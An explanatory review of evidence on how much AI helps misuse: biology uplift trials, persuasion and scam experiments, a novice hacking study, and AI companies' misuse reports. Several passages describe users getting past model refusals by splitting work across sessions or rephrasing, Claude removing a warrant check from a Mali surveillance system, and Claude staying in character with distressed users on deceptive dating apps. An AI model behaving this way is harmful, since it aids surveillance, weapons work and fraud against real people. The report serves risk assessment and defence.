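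The strongest sign that AI can replace specialist knowledge comes from a defensive exercise. Biologists, each paired with an LLM expert, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Three teams included specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. With Mythos 5, two of the three generalist teams outscored every specialist team. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but no team tried to do it without AI.

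When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, two specialist teams did slightly better than three generalist teams. Anthropic reports that graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists'. The specialists' remaining advantage came from spotting technical problems that the model had missed. Six teams in one round and five in the other are too few to establish how large that advantage is, but in both rounds it was much smaller than one would expect a specialist to have over an outsider.

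It is unclear whether AI would help someone cause harm as much as it helped these teams prevent it. Nobody carried out the plans in either kind of exercise, and the trials with harmful goals were less successful. One possible reason is that a defensive team can draw on a large open literature, while parts of weapons work are secret or have never been done.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that people find hard to write down, such as noticing that a culture looks unhealthy. Many sceptics think the need for it is the main reason AI won't produce a wave of amateur bioterrorists. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book on weapons programmes describes states struggling to pass on such skills. In Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she argues that something other than access to equipment must have held these programmes back, because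 biological equipment has peaceful uses and is sold openly.

Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* describes what might happen to someone working in a makeshift laboratory. They do not know which details matter, their cultures die, and they may not learn why for weeks, if ever. Such failures can occur at every step and affect one another. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* adds that a weapon also requires people to fit the stages of the work together and keep an organisation going, two requirements that assessments of AI tend to overlook.

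Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at SecureBio, disagree. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they argue that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to run a protocol and recognise common failures in weeks or months. Diagnosing an undocumented failure, by their estimate, takes years of experience. They accept that this last skill is a real barrier, but think the simplest routes to misuse don't require it.

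Jia and colleagues cite as evidence the 7,500 students who take part each year in iGEM, a competition to engineer organisms, and teenagers who have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. These examples show that many people can learn laboratory work. But most iGEM students have teachers and a university laboratory, and none of them has to hide their work.

The Active Site trial supports each side on a different point. Growing human cells is a standard example of a skill that people learn from a mentor, yet 55% of the internet group managed it alone, which fits SecureBio's view of basic techniques. But only nine of 153 people completed three tasks in a row, which fits the sceptics' view that difficulties accumulate. The reanalysis weakens the sceptics' explanation for some of these failures, because many people failed the DNA task by making a wrong choice that better written advice could have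 corrected.

The two sides also disagree about whether AI can supply tacit knowledge. Harvard's Belfer Center thinks LLMs and biological tools can already substitute for some knowledge that used to take decades to acquire. This is plausible for expert judgement, which specialists can often put into words when asked the right question. It is less plausible for manual skills such as pipetting, which novices have to practise. But if SecureBio is right that this practice takes only weeks, AI would not need to teach those skills. It would mainly contribute the judgement that is hard to get without a mentor.

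A 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, covered in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, also found that professional scientists use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. But AI could speed up a professional's experiments without making them possible for a beginner, or the reverse.

The history of state weapons programmes is a limited guide to what terrorists could do. States wanted weapons that an army could store and deliver reliably, and some of their programmes' failures came from secrecy and bad management. A terrorist might settle for much less, although Aum Shinrikyo also settled for less than an army would and still failed with anthrax.

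### Whether experts matter more than novices

Most trials have tested novices, because there are so many of them and because the most frightening possibility is that AI could make many more people capable of an attack. But experts may be the greater worry, because they have less left to learn. If AI's help grows gradually, it will first enable people who could almost carry out an attack already. A trial of novices might then show no effect until well after the danger had risen.

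AI can add more dangerous capability among a small group of specialists than among a much larger group of novices. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30,000 trained specialists each have a 10% chance of completing a certain dangerous project if they try, and AI raises it to 15%. The expected number of people able to do it rises by 1,500. If a million novices each have a 0.01% chance and AI raises it to 0.04%, the number rises by only 300. Most of the added capability lies with the specialists, even though AI quadrupled the novices' chances and raised the specialists' by only half. The harm also depends on how many people in each group want to attack, which no trial can measure.

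The evidence is mixed on whether people with more expertise gain more from AI. In OpenAI's 2024 study, the experts improved more than the students. Among chemists who tested Mythos 5, those who knew more got more from it. But several specialists who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most in areas where they knew least. One of them suspected that people fail to notice errors outside their own field.

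Both patterns could be real. A biologist moving into an unfamiliar branch of biology already knows how to question a source and run an experiment, and mainly lacks facts, which an LLM can supply. Scientists with general training would then gain the most from current models, as the crop-disease exercises also suggest. If so, the number of people able to do specialist work could grow a lot before complete novices became dangerous.

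AI seems to save specialists time more than it gives them new abilities. The biology experts who tested Mythos 5.1 gave it a median rating of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. They also rated the attack plans they had made with it as largely feasible, but they were assessing their own work.

### What the trials have left out

No published trial has compared trained biologists with and without AI in a wet lab, although they may be the group that matters most. No one has published a repeat of the Active Site trial with models from 2026 either. A repeat would be slow, and it would have to be larger or give people more time so that more than a handful finish. Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that anyone could run such a trial for every new model. They suggest using a few large trials to find out where AI helps, then building quicker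 tests that focus on those areas.

The laboratory trials also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Participants did not have to find a laboratory, buy materials without attracting attention or protect themselves from a dangerous organism, and no ethical trial will include making or releasing a real weapon. But participants worked alone for weeks, whereas a determined terrorist group could divide up the work and might have years to do it. In the Active Site trial, novices used general chatbots, not agents that operate biological design tools for them.

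Some of these omissions make AI look less useful to an attacker than it might be, and others make an attack look easier than it is. For example, filters were off throughout the Active Site trial, so participants got more help than a member of the public should get from the same companies' products. An attacker using a good open-weight model would also face no filters, but might have nobody to explain why their cell cultures keep dying.

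## Experiments on persuasion, scams and novice hackers

Unlike in biology, researchers studying persuasion can directly measure the outcome, a change of mind. They can also recruit far more participants, with nearly 77,000 in the largest persuasion study compared with 153 in Active Site's laboratory trial. But changing one person's mind about a tax or a candidate usually does little harm, so the severity of political manipulation depends on how many people a campaign reaches, how long the effect lasts and whether anyone acts on it.

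### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest study. Adults in the UK rated their agreement with a political statement, talked for an average of nine minutes to an LLM that argued for one side, and rated the statement again. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, the average setup moved opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. With GPT-4o, a conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

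The team tested 19 models on 707 issues and varied the models' training and instructions.

| Change to the chatbot | Added shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of one seven months older | 3.5 points |
| Having a second AI pick the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open-weight models) | 2.3 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 points |
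| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 points |
| Giving the model personal information about the user | 0.4 points |

AI was more persuasive when it made many factual claims. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Personal information made the least difference, although many people fear that AI will tailor propaganda to each voter.

In the second row, picking the best draft raised a small open-weight Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This result matters most for misuse because a propagandist with a modest budget could do the same.

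The most persuasive setups were also less accurate. Fact-checking software rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but telling the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The team estimated a shift of 15.9 points for a chatbot that combined all the most persuasive features, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims. When the team told a Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

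### Conversations with voters

Elections are a harder test, because many people have already decided whom they prefer. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature* in December 2025, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Polskie Radio reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, roughly four times the effect of video adverts in experiments during earlier campaigns. The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump. These are points on a 0-to-100 scale of support, not percentages of voters who switched sides.

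Vargiu and Nai (2025) add in their commentary on the research, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, that about a third of the effect remained a month later. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where chatbots moved voters' ratings of candidates by ten points on average, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The shift also reached double digits in Massachusetts on a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, perhaps because voters had weaker opinions about it than about Trump.

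Lin and colleagues told the models to stick to facts, but models supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). They may have been more guarded than the targets of a covert campaign, but they had also agreed to listen.

### AI against skilled persuaders

Propagandists could always hire people, so AI helps them most if it persuades better or more cheaply than those people do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared people with newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had text conversations without being told whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

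| Persuader | Shift in opinion compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI limited to a debater's speed and message length | About 10 points |
| AI without limits | About 13 points |

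The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. No human persuader in the first two experiments did better than the AI average. Among people who had opposed the persuader's position, 48% ended up supporting it when the persuader was AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

Speed seems to explain the gap. The AI wrote 294 words almost instantly, while a debater needed about 95 seconds to write 54. When the team slowed the AI down and shortened its messages, it only tied with the coached debaters. A phone call or doorstep conversation would also limit an AI to roughly human speed, so its advantage might be much smaller there.

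People were also poor at spotting false claims. Whether listeners felt lied to had almost no connection with the share of the persuader's claims that were wrong. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, which suggests that propagandists can lie without becoming less persuasive.

Both effects had mostly faded when the team contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

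### From opinions to actions

A changed opinion matters more if it changes what someone does. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had 14,779 UK adults talk to an AI for about seven minutes. The AI then invited them to sign a real petition with their own name and email address. People the AI had tried to persuade were more likely to sign than people who had a neutral conversation, by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 points in the other.

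Of the eight strategies tested, arguing with facts about the issue was the most effective at changing opinions but the least effective at gaining signatures. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who disagreed with the petition, but gained signatures mainly among those who already agreed. An influence operation might therefore achieve more by getting sympathisers to act than by converting opponents, and experiments that measure only opinions would miss this.

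AI can also persuade people to give up money, at least in small amounts. In their last experiment with skilled persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues let people donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with AI raised the average donation by 21p, compared with 7p for professional canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

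Giving people good reasons to change their minds is a normal part of politics, so none of this is necessarily manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some participants discussed a public policy, others an investment and others a health supplement.

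In each case, about a third of the participants read one-sided information cards and the rest talked to the model, which had a hidden goal. In half of those conversations, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency. In the other half, they gave it the same kind of goal but told it not to deceive anyone.

In the policy conversations, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when told to and in 8.8% when not. The extra manipulation made no significant difference to people's opinions or actions. With or without that instruction, the model was more effective than the cards at changing opinions and getting people to back a petition, but it did not significantly increase donations.

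The model had its strongest effects on investment. People who had talked to either version were more likely than those who had read the cards to change their preferred fund and to stake a bonus on their choice. The funds were invented, and the bonus was only about a dollar. On health, the model changed some people's preferences but did not significantly change what they did.

Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, perhaps because they put people off or because the model used them more on people who were already resisting. Together with the evidence on factual claims, this suggests that AI can persuade people without psychological tricks. A filter that detects only obvious manipulation could therefore miss an effective campaign. The results also differed between countries, with India differing most from the others, so findings from British volunteers may not apply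 everywhere.

### Why an experiment may not predict a campaign

Researchers pay people to take part in these experiments, but a real campaign first has to get someone to talk to its chatbot. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) measured how difficult that is in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They began with two survey experiments on more than 10,000 people, in which a conversation with Claude was about as persuasive as a campaign video. In the first experiment, both raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents by about 13 points, of which about 5 remained five weeks later.

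They then placed adverts on Meta's platforms offering people $1 to talk to the chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert, 73 (less than 1%) sent at least two messages.

Chen and colleagues estimated that changing one voter's mind would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video adverts. But they assumed that all of the chatbot's effect in the survey would carry over to a real campaign, compared with only 1% of the video's effect. The 1% was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted, and the median estimate was 14%.

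If 14% of the effect remained in both cases, the cost would be about $7 with video and $530 with unpaid chatbot conversations. The gap is large because showing someone a video costs about five cents, whereas getting someone to have one of those conversations costs $3.68. The chatbot's effect should probably be reduced less than the video's, because people who choose to talk are more attentive than people waiting for an advert to end. Even so, the evidence does not show that chatbots persuade people more cheaply than video.

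The chatbot in this study may also have been less persuasive than it could have been, because its instructions emphasised listening and building rapport, following a method called deep canvassing. In the *Science* study, models told to use deep canvassing persuaded fewer people than models simply told to be as persuasive as possible.

Real voters also hear from the other side. In most of these experiments, participants heard one argument and answered questions straight away. During an election, the same people might talk to a rival's chatbot, see hostile adverts and argue with relatives. If both sides have equally good AI, much of the persuasive effect could cancel out. Vargiu and Nai note that people can also avoid a source they don't want to hear from.

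Most of the effect disappears within months, so a conversation in January would do little to change a vote in November. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but these experiments did not test that.

### Why small effects could still matter

A campaign needs to change only a few minds if the vote is close. Suppose a state has 5 million voters and a campaign shows all of them the $1 offer that Chen and colleagues used. At the same response rate, about 44,000 would have a conversation, and the campaign would spend about $160,000 in total. If those conversations left support among these voters 5 percentage points higher on election day, the campaign would gain about 2,200 votes, or about 310 if only 14% of that effect survived.

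Either number could decide an extremely close election, and $160,000 is a small sum for a foreign government. But the campaign would already have shown its advert to every voter, so running more copies of the AI would not gain it more votes. It would have to make the offer more attractive or find another way to reach people. The calculation also treats a change of opinion about a policy as a vote, so it probably overstates the campaign's effect.

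The limit on reach does not apply to whoever controls a chatbot that people already use. If a company or government secretly adjusted a chatbot with 10 million users in one country and changed the minds of 0.5% of them on some question, that would be 50,000 people. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies that build persuasive AI could gain power because they can decide which positions it will argue for. This misuse would need no fake accounts or adverts, which might make it harder for outsiders to notice.

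### Phishing and romance scams

Fraud relies on similar persuasive skills, but its victims can lose their life savings, far more than a voter usually loses by changing their mind about a tax. Researchers can't ethically take people's savings, so, as in biology, they stop their experiments before the real harm. They measure whether people click a link, trust a stranger or do what the stranger asks.

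Spear phishing means sending deceptive messages written for a particular person. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) describes an experiment in which people received emails from one of four sources.

| Source of the email | Recipients who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Control emails | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI working alone | 54% |
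| AI with human corrections | 56% |

An expert who switched to AI would get almost no extra clicks, but would save time and could write to many more people. A less skilled criminal whose own emails did no better than the control emails could get more than four times as many clicks by using AI. This gives some support to the simulated experts' estimates in Murray and colleagues' risk models, in which AI increased losses most for amateur phishing.

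After someone clicks, a criminal still has to complete several steps to steal money. Suppose 1,000 people receive such an email and 540 click. If one in ten of those enters a password, and the criminal steals from one in ten of those accounts, about five people lose money. Banks and security software can stop the fraud at these later steps, and better writing does not help a criminal get past them. The experiment therefore shows that AI can write emails that people click on, but it does not measure how much money AI would help criminals steal.

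The evidence on text messages is weaker. *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024) compares messages written by GPT-4 and by people, but the pilot had only 25 targets, so one person's response changes the overall rate by four percentage points.

Romance scams take much longer than phishing. In "romance-baiting", a criminal spends days or weeks building an emotional relationship with a victim before exploiting it for money. According to *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), criminal groups currently rely on trafficked or coerced workers, who each manage dozens of conversations from guarded compounds. This is expensive and exposes the groups to the police, so they have good reason to automate the work.

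To test whether AI could do the work, the researchers had participants exchange messages for seven days with either a human or an LLM posing as one. Participants trusted the LLM significantly more. When asked to do a task, 46% of those talking to the LLM complied, compared with 18% of those talking to a human.

These results are more worrying than the phishing ones, because the AI did better than people at the part of the scam that takes the most labour. If it worked as well for criminals, they could run many more scams without holding workers captive. But the experiment covered only the stages in which a scammer wins trust, and it lasted a week, which is short for this kind of scam. A person who does a small favour for a new friend may still refuse to send their savings.

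The charity experiment comes closer to measuring whether people will pay, because they gave up real money after talking with an AI. But the money was a £1 bonus they had just received, and it went to a charity they had probably heard of. Neither experiment shows how often an AI could persuade someone to send $10,000 to a stranger. Records of actual losses are better evidence of that.

### Novice hackers

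Schachner and Wachter (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, examined whether AI lets a beginner do hacking that previously took years of practice. They followed one undergraduate who had no experience of hacking puzzles but had worked with computer systems for about six years. The student used an AI agent on five puzzles from an Austrian competition. For comparison, the researchers surveyed 29 people who had tried the competition's puzzles the year before.

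| Puzzle difficulty | Surveyed competitors who solved it | Competitors' average time | Student with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 16 of 18 | 1.8 hours | Solved in 7 hours |
| Easy (web security) | 7 of 7 | 0.8 hours | Solved in 1 hour |
| Easy (decoding a message) | 10 of 10 | 2.3 hours | Solved in 1 hour |
| Medium | 1 of 4 | 3.3 hours | Unsolved after 10 hours |
| Hard | 2 of 4 | 7.7 hours | Solved in 4 hours |

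The student solved four of the five puzzles, roughly matching intermediate competitors. The student usually tried more approaches than they did and spent less time on each. Before the study, the student had found hacking intimidating and had not known where to start. The AI helped most by suggesting approaches and breaking the work into steps. If this encourages more people to try hacking, it could matter for crime as well as education.

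The study can't measure uplift, however, because nobody knows how the same student would have done without AI. The student was also one of the two researchers, and had six years of computer work, a considerable advantage over a beginner. Only four competitors reported their times on each of the two hardest puzzles, and they did so from memory. A proper estimate would require many beginners, randomly assigned to work with or without AI, as in the Active Site trial.

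The student mostly used Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than today's models. On the beginner puzzle, the student had to do a calculation by hand because the agent could not use a debugging tool correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra can now break through a simulated company network without human help. A beginner with unrestricted access to such a model might hardly need to learn hacking. A new trial would therefore need to test other abilities, such as choosing a target, getting past a model's safeguards and noticing when the model has gone wrong.

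## What AI companies detect on their own services

Experiments estimate what AI could add to a crime, but they can't show what criminals and governments actually do with it. AI companies have some of the best records of this, because people who misuse a chatbot send their requests through the company's computers. These records are good evidence that a kind of misuse happens, but much weaker evidence of how common it is or how much harm it does.

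### How companies find and report misuse

According to *Threat Intelligence*, Anthropic's page on its methods, the company finds suspicious activity through automated detection, enforcement staff, outside partners and public information. Investigators then review what the user was doing and try to identify who is behind it. The company bans the accounts, adjusts its filters and sometimes shares its findings with governments and other companies. Tips are important. For example, a group that tracks the Russian mercenary company Wagner alerted Anthropic to one propaganda operation, and OpenAI alerted it to another in Kenya.

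The most detailed public account of such cases is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams, biological misuse, conventional weapons and the illicit copying of AI models. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new, and warns that they are not typical.

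Apart from one case of copying, the cases involved the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not its stronger Fable and Mythos models. They therefore provide little evidence of what criminals could do with the models that did best in recent hacking tests.

### Espionage and extortion

One espionage operation matched public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies, think tanks and drone makers. They took email records from at least eight organisations, a complete software kit for a drone's vision system, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

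AI did some of the work at every stage, from building lists of targets to organising hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. It also reworked the group's tools when security software detected them. Detection normally slows attackers down, but Anthropic thinks capable groups could now, at least in theory, recover faster than defenders can respond. The stolen drone technology might lead to deaths in the war in Ukraine, but outsiders may never learn whether it did.

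The data-extortion case involved several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to increase the pressure to pay. They also reached an airline's systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. One affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate then collected login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

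Anthropic gives no total for ransoms paid or for later fraud against people whose data ShinyHunters stole. The group was already known for large thefts, so AI can't account for all of the harm.

Anthropic judges uplift by how much AI increases the speed, scale and depth of an operation. It believes that a year earlier, campaigns like these would have required many skilled people. This is an informed opinion, but it can't be checked directly because nobody can observe the same criminals working without AI.

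The best support for this is the case of a French-speaking activist who apparently worked alone. The activist targeted 42 organisations, including European political parties and media outlets, and got into at least 14. They also built a dark web service that let users search by name for people affiliated with a political movement. Someone listed there might face harassment for years, and ransom figures would not include that harm.

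### A year of banned hacking accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a better idea of ordinary misuse because it covers a larger sample, 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It classifies each user's actions using the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, which Murray and colleagues also used in their risk models.

Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3%) used Claude to develop malicious software. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move from computer to computer inside a victim's network. Most of these attackers used AI to prepare, whereas in Anthropic's September cases attackers often used AI in the break-in itself. This may be because Anthropic chose striking cases, or because attackers changed how they used AI after the study ended.

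Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% to 56% between the first and second halves of the year. Better detection may explain part of the increase.

The score doesn't measure damage. Its parts are added instead of multiplied, so an account with no known victims can still get a high total from two of them. Guru and colleagues chose this method to notice dangerous tools before anyone uses them. It makes sense for deciding which accounts to investigate, but would be a poor way to compare hacking with fraud.

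An attacker's technical skill also had only a weak correlation (0.28) with the rest of the score. This fits the idea that AI narrows the gap between experts and amateurs. However, the sample contains only people Anthropic caught, and the most skilled attackers may be the best at avoiding detection. It also leaves out banned accounts whose activity Anthropic could not describe in enough detail.

### Propaganda, surveillance and scams

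AI greatly increased the amount of material the influence operations produced, but that material seldom attracted an audience. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 250 fake accounts on X promoted them. Few real people seem to have responded. Anthropic placed the operation in Category Two of the Breakout Scale, which runs from One (material confined to a single community on one platform) to Six.

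Anthropic rated eight of its nine influence operations, placing one in Category One, three in Category Two, three in Category Three and one in Category Four. The Category Four operation broadcast pro-Russian material daily on a radio station in the Central African Republic. Wagner had set up the station in 2017, so the operation did not need AI to find listeners. This agrees with the advertising experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which getting people's attention was the hardest part.

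Surveillance works without a willing audience, and a government can arrest the people it watches. In Mali, a consultant who probably worked with the state intelligence service used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. Claude did most of the software engineering. At the consultant's request, it also removed the warrant requirement from the part that writes a dossier on any phone number.

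Anthropic doesn't identify anyone the system has harmed, but it cites Human Rights Watch and the US State Department, which have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists. Banning the consultant stopped further help from Claude but did not affect the finished system, which runs on local computers with a local AI model.

In the scam case, a Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps whose users believed they were talking only to people. In two weeks of April 2026, at least 25,000 people exchanged messages with more than 4,700 characters played by Claude. The characters sent about 2.36 million messages, an average of up to 94 per person, and users paid to keep talking. The studio also recruited real people to make video calls, which Claude could not do.

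Anthropic doesn't estimate what the users lost. They may have lost less money than victims of investment fraud, but some were clearly vulnerable. These users told the characters about serious illness or acute distress, and Claude stayed in character.

TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* describes a comparable OpenAI case from 2026, in which members of a scam network in Poipet, Cambodia, used ChatGPT for romance, investment and fake police scams. *ChatGPT成诈骗工具，OpenAI重拳出击* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, adds that the first tip came from WhatsApp. OpenAI did not know how much the network took in total, but its members mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars. Members also generated material about human trafficking and forced crime, which suggests that AI had not replaced coerced workers there.

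### A failed rocket test

Anthropic describes six cases involving conventional weapons. In the one that came closest to direct violence, a group in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket and two longer-range missile projects. Its members used several copies of Claude in place of software engineers, giving each copy a different job. The safeguards blocked many of their requests, but the group hid its purpose and split the work across sessions.

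The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group has deployed a working weapon. The case is still serious, because the group already had a rocket to test and mainly needed engineering help. It had also built simulation software that works without Claude, so it could continue after Anthropic banned its accounts.

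### The five biology cases

Anthropic believes it is the first company to publish evidence of possible misuse of its own service for biological weapons. The users in the five cases were working scientists in places where Anthropic does not offer its services. None of the cases involved a known terrorist or an amateur trying to make a weapon.

| Users | What Claude did | Why the case concerned Anthropic |
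|---|---|---|
| Virologists using a platform that served civilian and military institutions | Refused help with a grant application, but later edited research documents | The work could make a virus more dangerous, and a military institute was to host it |
| A researcher with a credible affiliation | Helped plan studies, analyse data and edit text | The work concerned bird flu viruses with pandemic potential |
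| A customer of a reseller | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour | The findings could help someone weaken a virus or make one more harmful |
| A researcher in a state-supported programme | Helped build a collection of venom toxins and a system for designing new ones | The stated aim was medicine, but the system could also produce harmful compounds |
| A researcher in a national programme | Helped redesign toxins and write progress reports | The researcher asked Claude to keep some descriptions vague |

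Anthropic could not determine whether any of the users intended harm, and says it is not accusing them of it. The same research can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. The company acted because the users had evaded its regional restrictions, and because some of the work was dangerous enough that it did not want to give them the benefit of the doubt. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries to protect the scientists, which also prevents outsiders from checking its judgement.

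Secrecy is weak evidence of a weapons programme in these cases. A scientist in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve has to hide their location to use Claude, even for ordinary medical research. Anthropic points out that sophisticated weapons programmes can look harmless, and most researchers in the Soviet programme Biopreparat did not know its purpose. That is a good reason for caution, but it also means innocent research and a well-hidden programme may look the same. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of use linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

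The help also varied. In the bird flu case, filters limited the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the help to be mostly clerical. Writing a grant application in an hour saves a scientist a lot of time, but much work remains between an application and a laboratory result. In the two toxin cases, the filters let most of the work through by design, because they were meant to stop novices from making known weapons.

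Anthropic thinks the cases show that state-linked scientists doing risky research want American models and will evade controls to get them. It does not regard the cases as evidence of an imminent biological threat made possible by Claude. The cases are relevant to the worry that AI may help experts more than novices. They provide almost no evidence of how many people would attempt an attack, the number that matters most in Righetti's estimate of bioterrorism risk.

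### How much the companies think AI adds

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described attackers who added AI to their existing methods to save time and make fewer mistakes. A month later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) announced a "new operational phase", in which attackers used AI for more than productivity and deployed malware that changed its behaviour as it ran.

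In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) again stressed productivity, but by May the group was describing use on an industrial scale. Google also reported attack code for a previously unknown software flaw, the first such code it believes was developed with AI. The attackers planned to use the code widely, but Google may have prevented this by finding it first.

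Anthropic makes the strongest claim, that AI has collapsed the gap in labour and tools between state hackers and individuals, but it also says that none of its cases depended on an entirely new technique. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* sums this up as cheaper attacks rather than new ones.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's positions are closer than they sound. If AI lets one criminal do the work of ten with familiar methods, OpenAI can call it efficiency and Anthropic can call it a new threat. The harm to a hospital that loses its patient records is much the same whether or not the method was new.

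The companies also see different users. Of the 832 accounts in the study, 80% used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so Anthropic is well placed to see AI doing technical work. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) mostly covered influence campaigns and scams, where AI often writes or translates text. Google can also draw on its subsidiary Mandiant, which investigates computer break-ins for the victims.

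In July 2026, Microsoft published a report on a method of stealing data through hotel Wi-Fi, which it called CaptiveCrunch. Anthropic later described the same method in the Russian espionage case. A second company's report makes it more likely that the attacks happened as Anthropic describes, but it does not show how much harder they would have been without AI.

The disagreement is clearest for influence operations, where the campaigns with the widest reach may owe little to AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers a Russian campaign that ran a fake research centre in Latin America. OpenAI put the campaign in Category Five, the highest level of any it had disrupted so far, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). But the Russians mainly used ChatGPT to write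 reports to a superior.

They also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). But much of the centre's published work appeared to be original research by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians. Anthropic's French case had far more AI-written text but far less reach.

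### What monitoring misses

Users can hide a harmful project by dividing it into harmless-looking parts, and they can sometimes get past a refusal by rephrasing the request. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian developer of surveillance software, but its safeguards worked less well when the developer spread the job over many smaller sessions. Claude also refused to write a weekly report on suppressing unrest for a user in China, but when the user rephrased the request, Claude produced guidance naming ten private citizens for the authorities to control.

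Criminals can also hide behind real customers. The ShinyHunters affiliates stole AI access keys from their victims and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Such traffic at first appears to Anthropic to come from the key's owner. Anthropic has agreed not to keep some business customers' conversations, and the virology platform used a service covered by such an agreement to hide its content. Anthropic banned the platform's accounts, but the operator was back within days.

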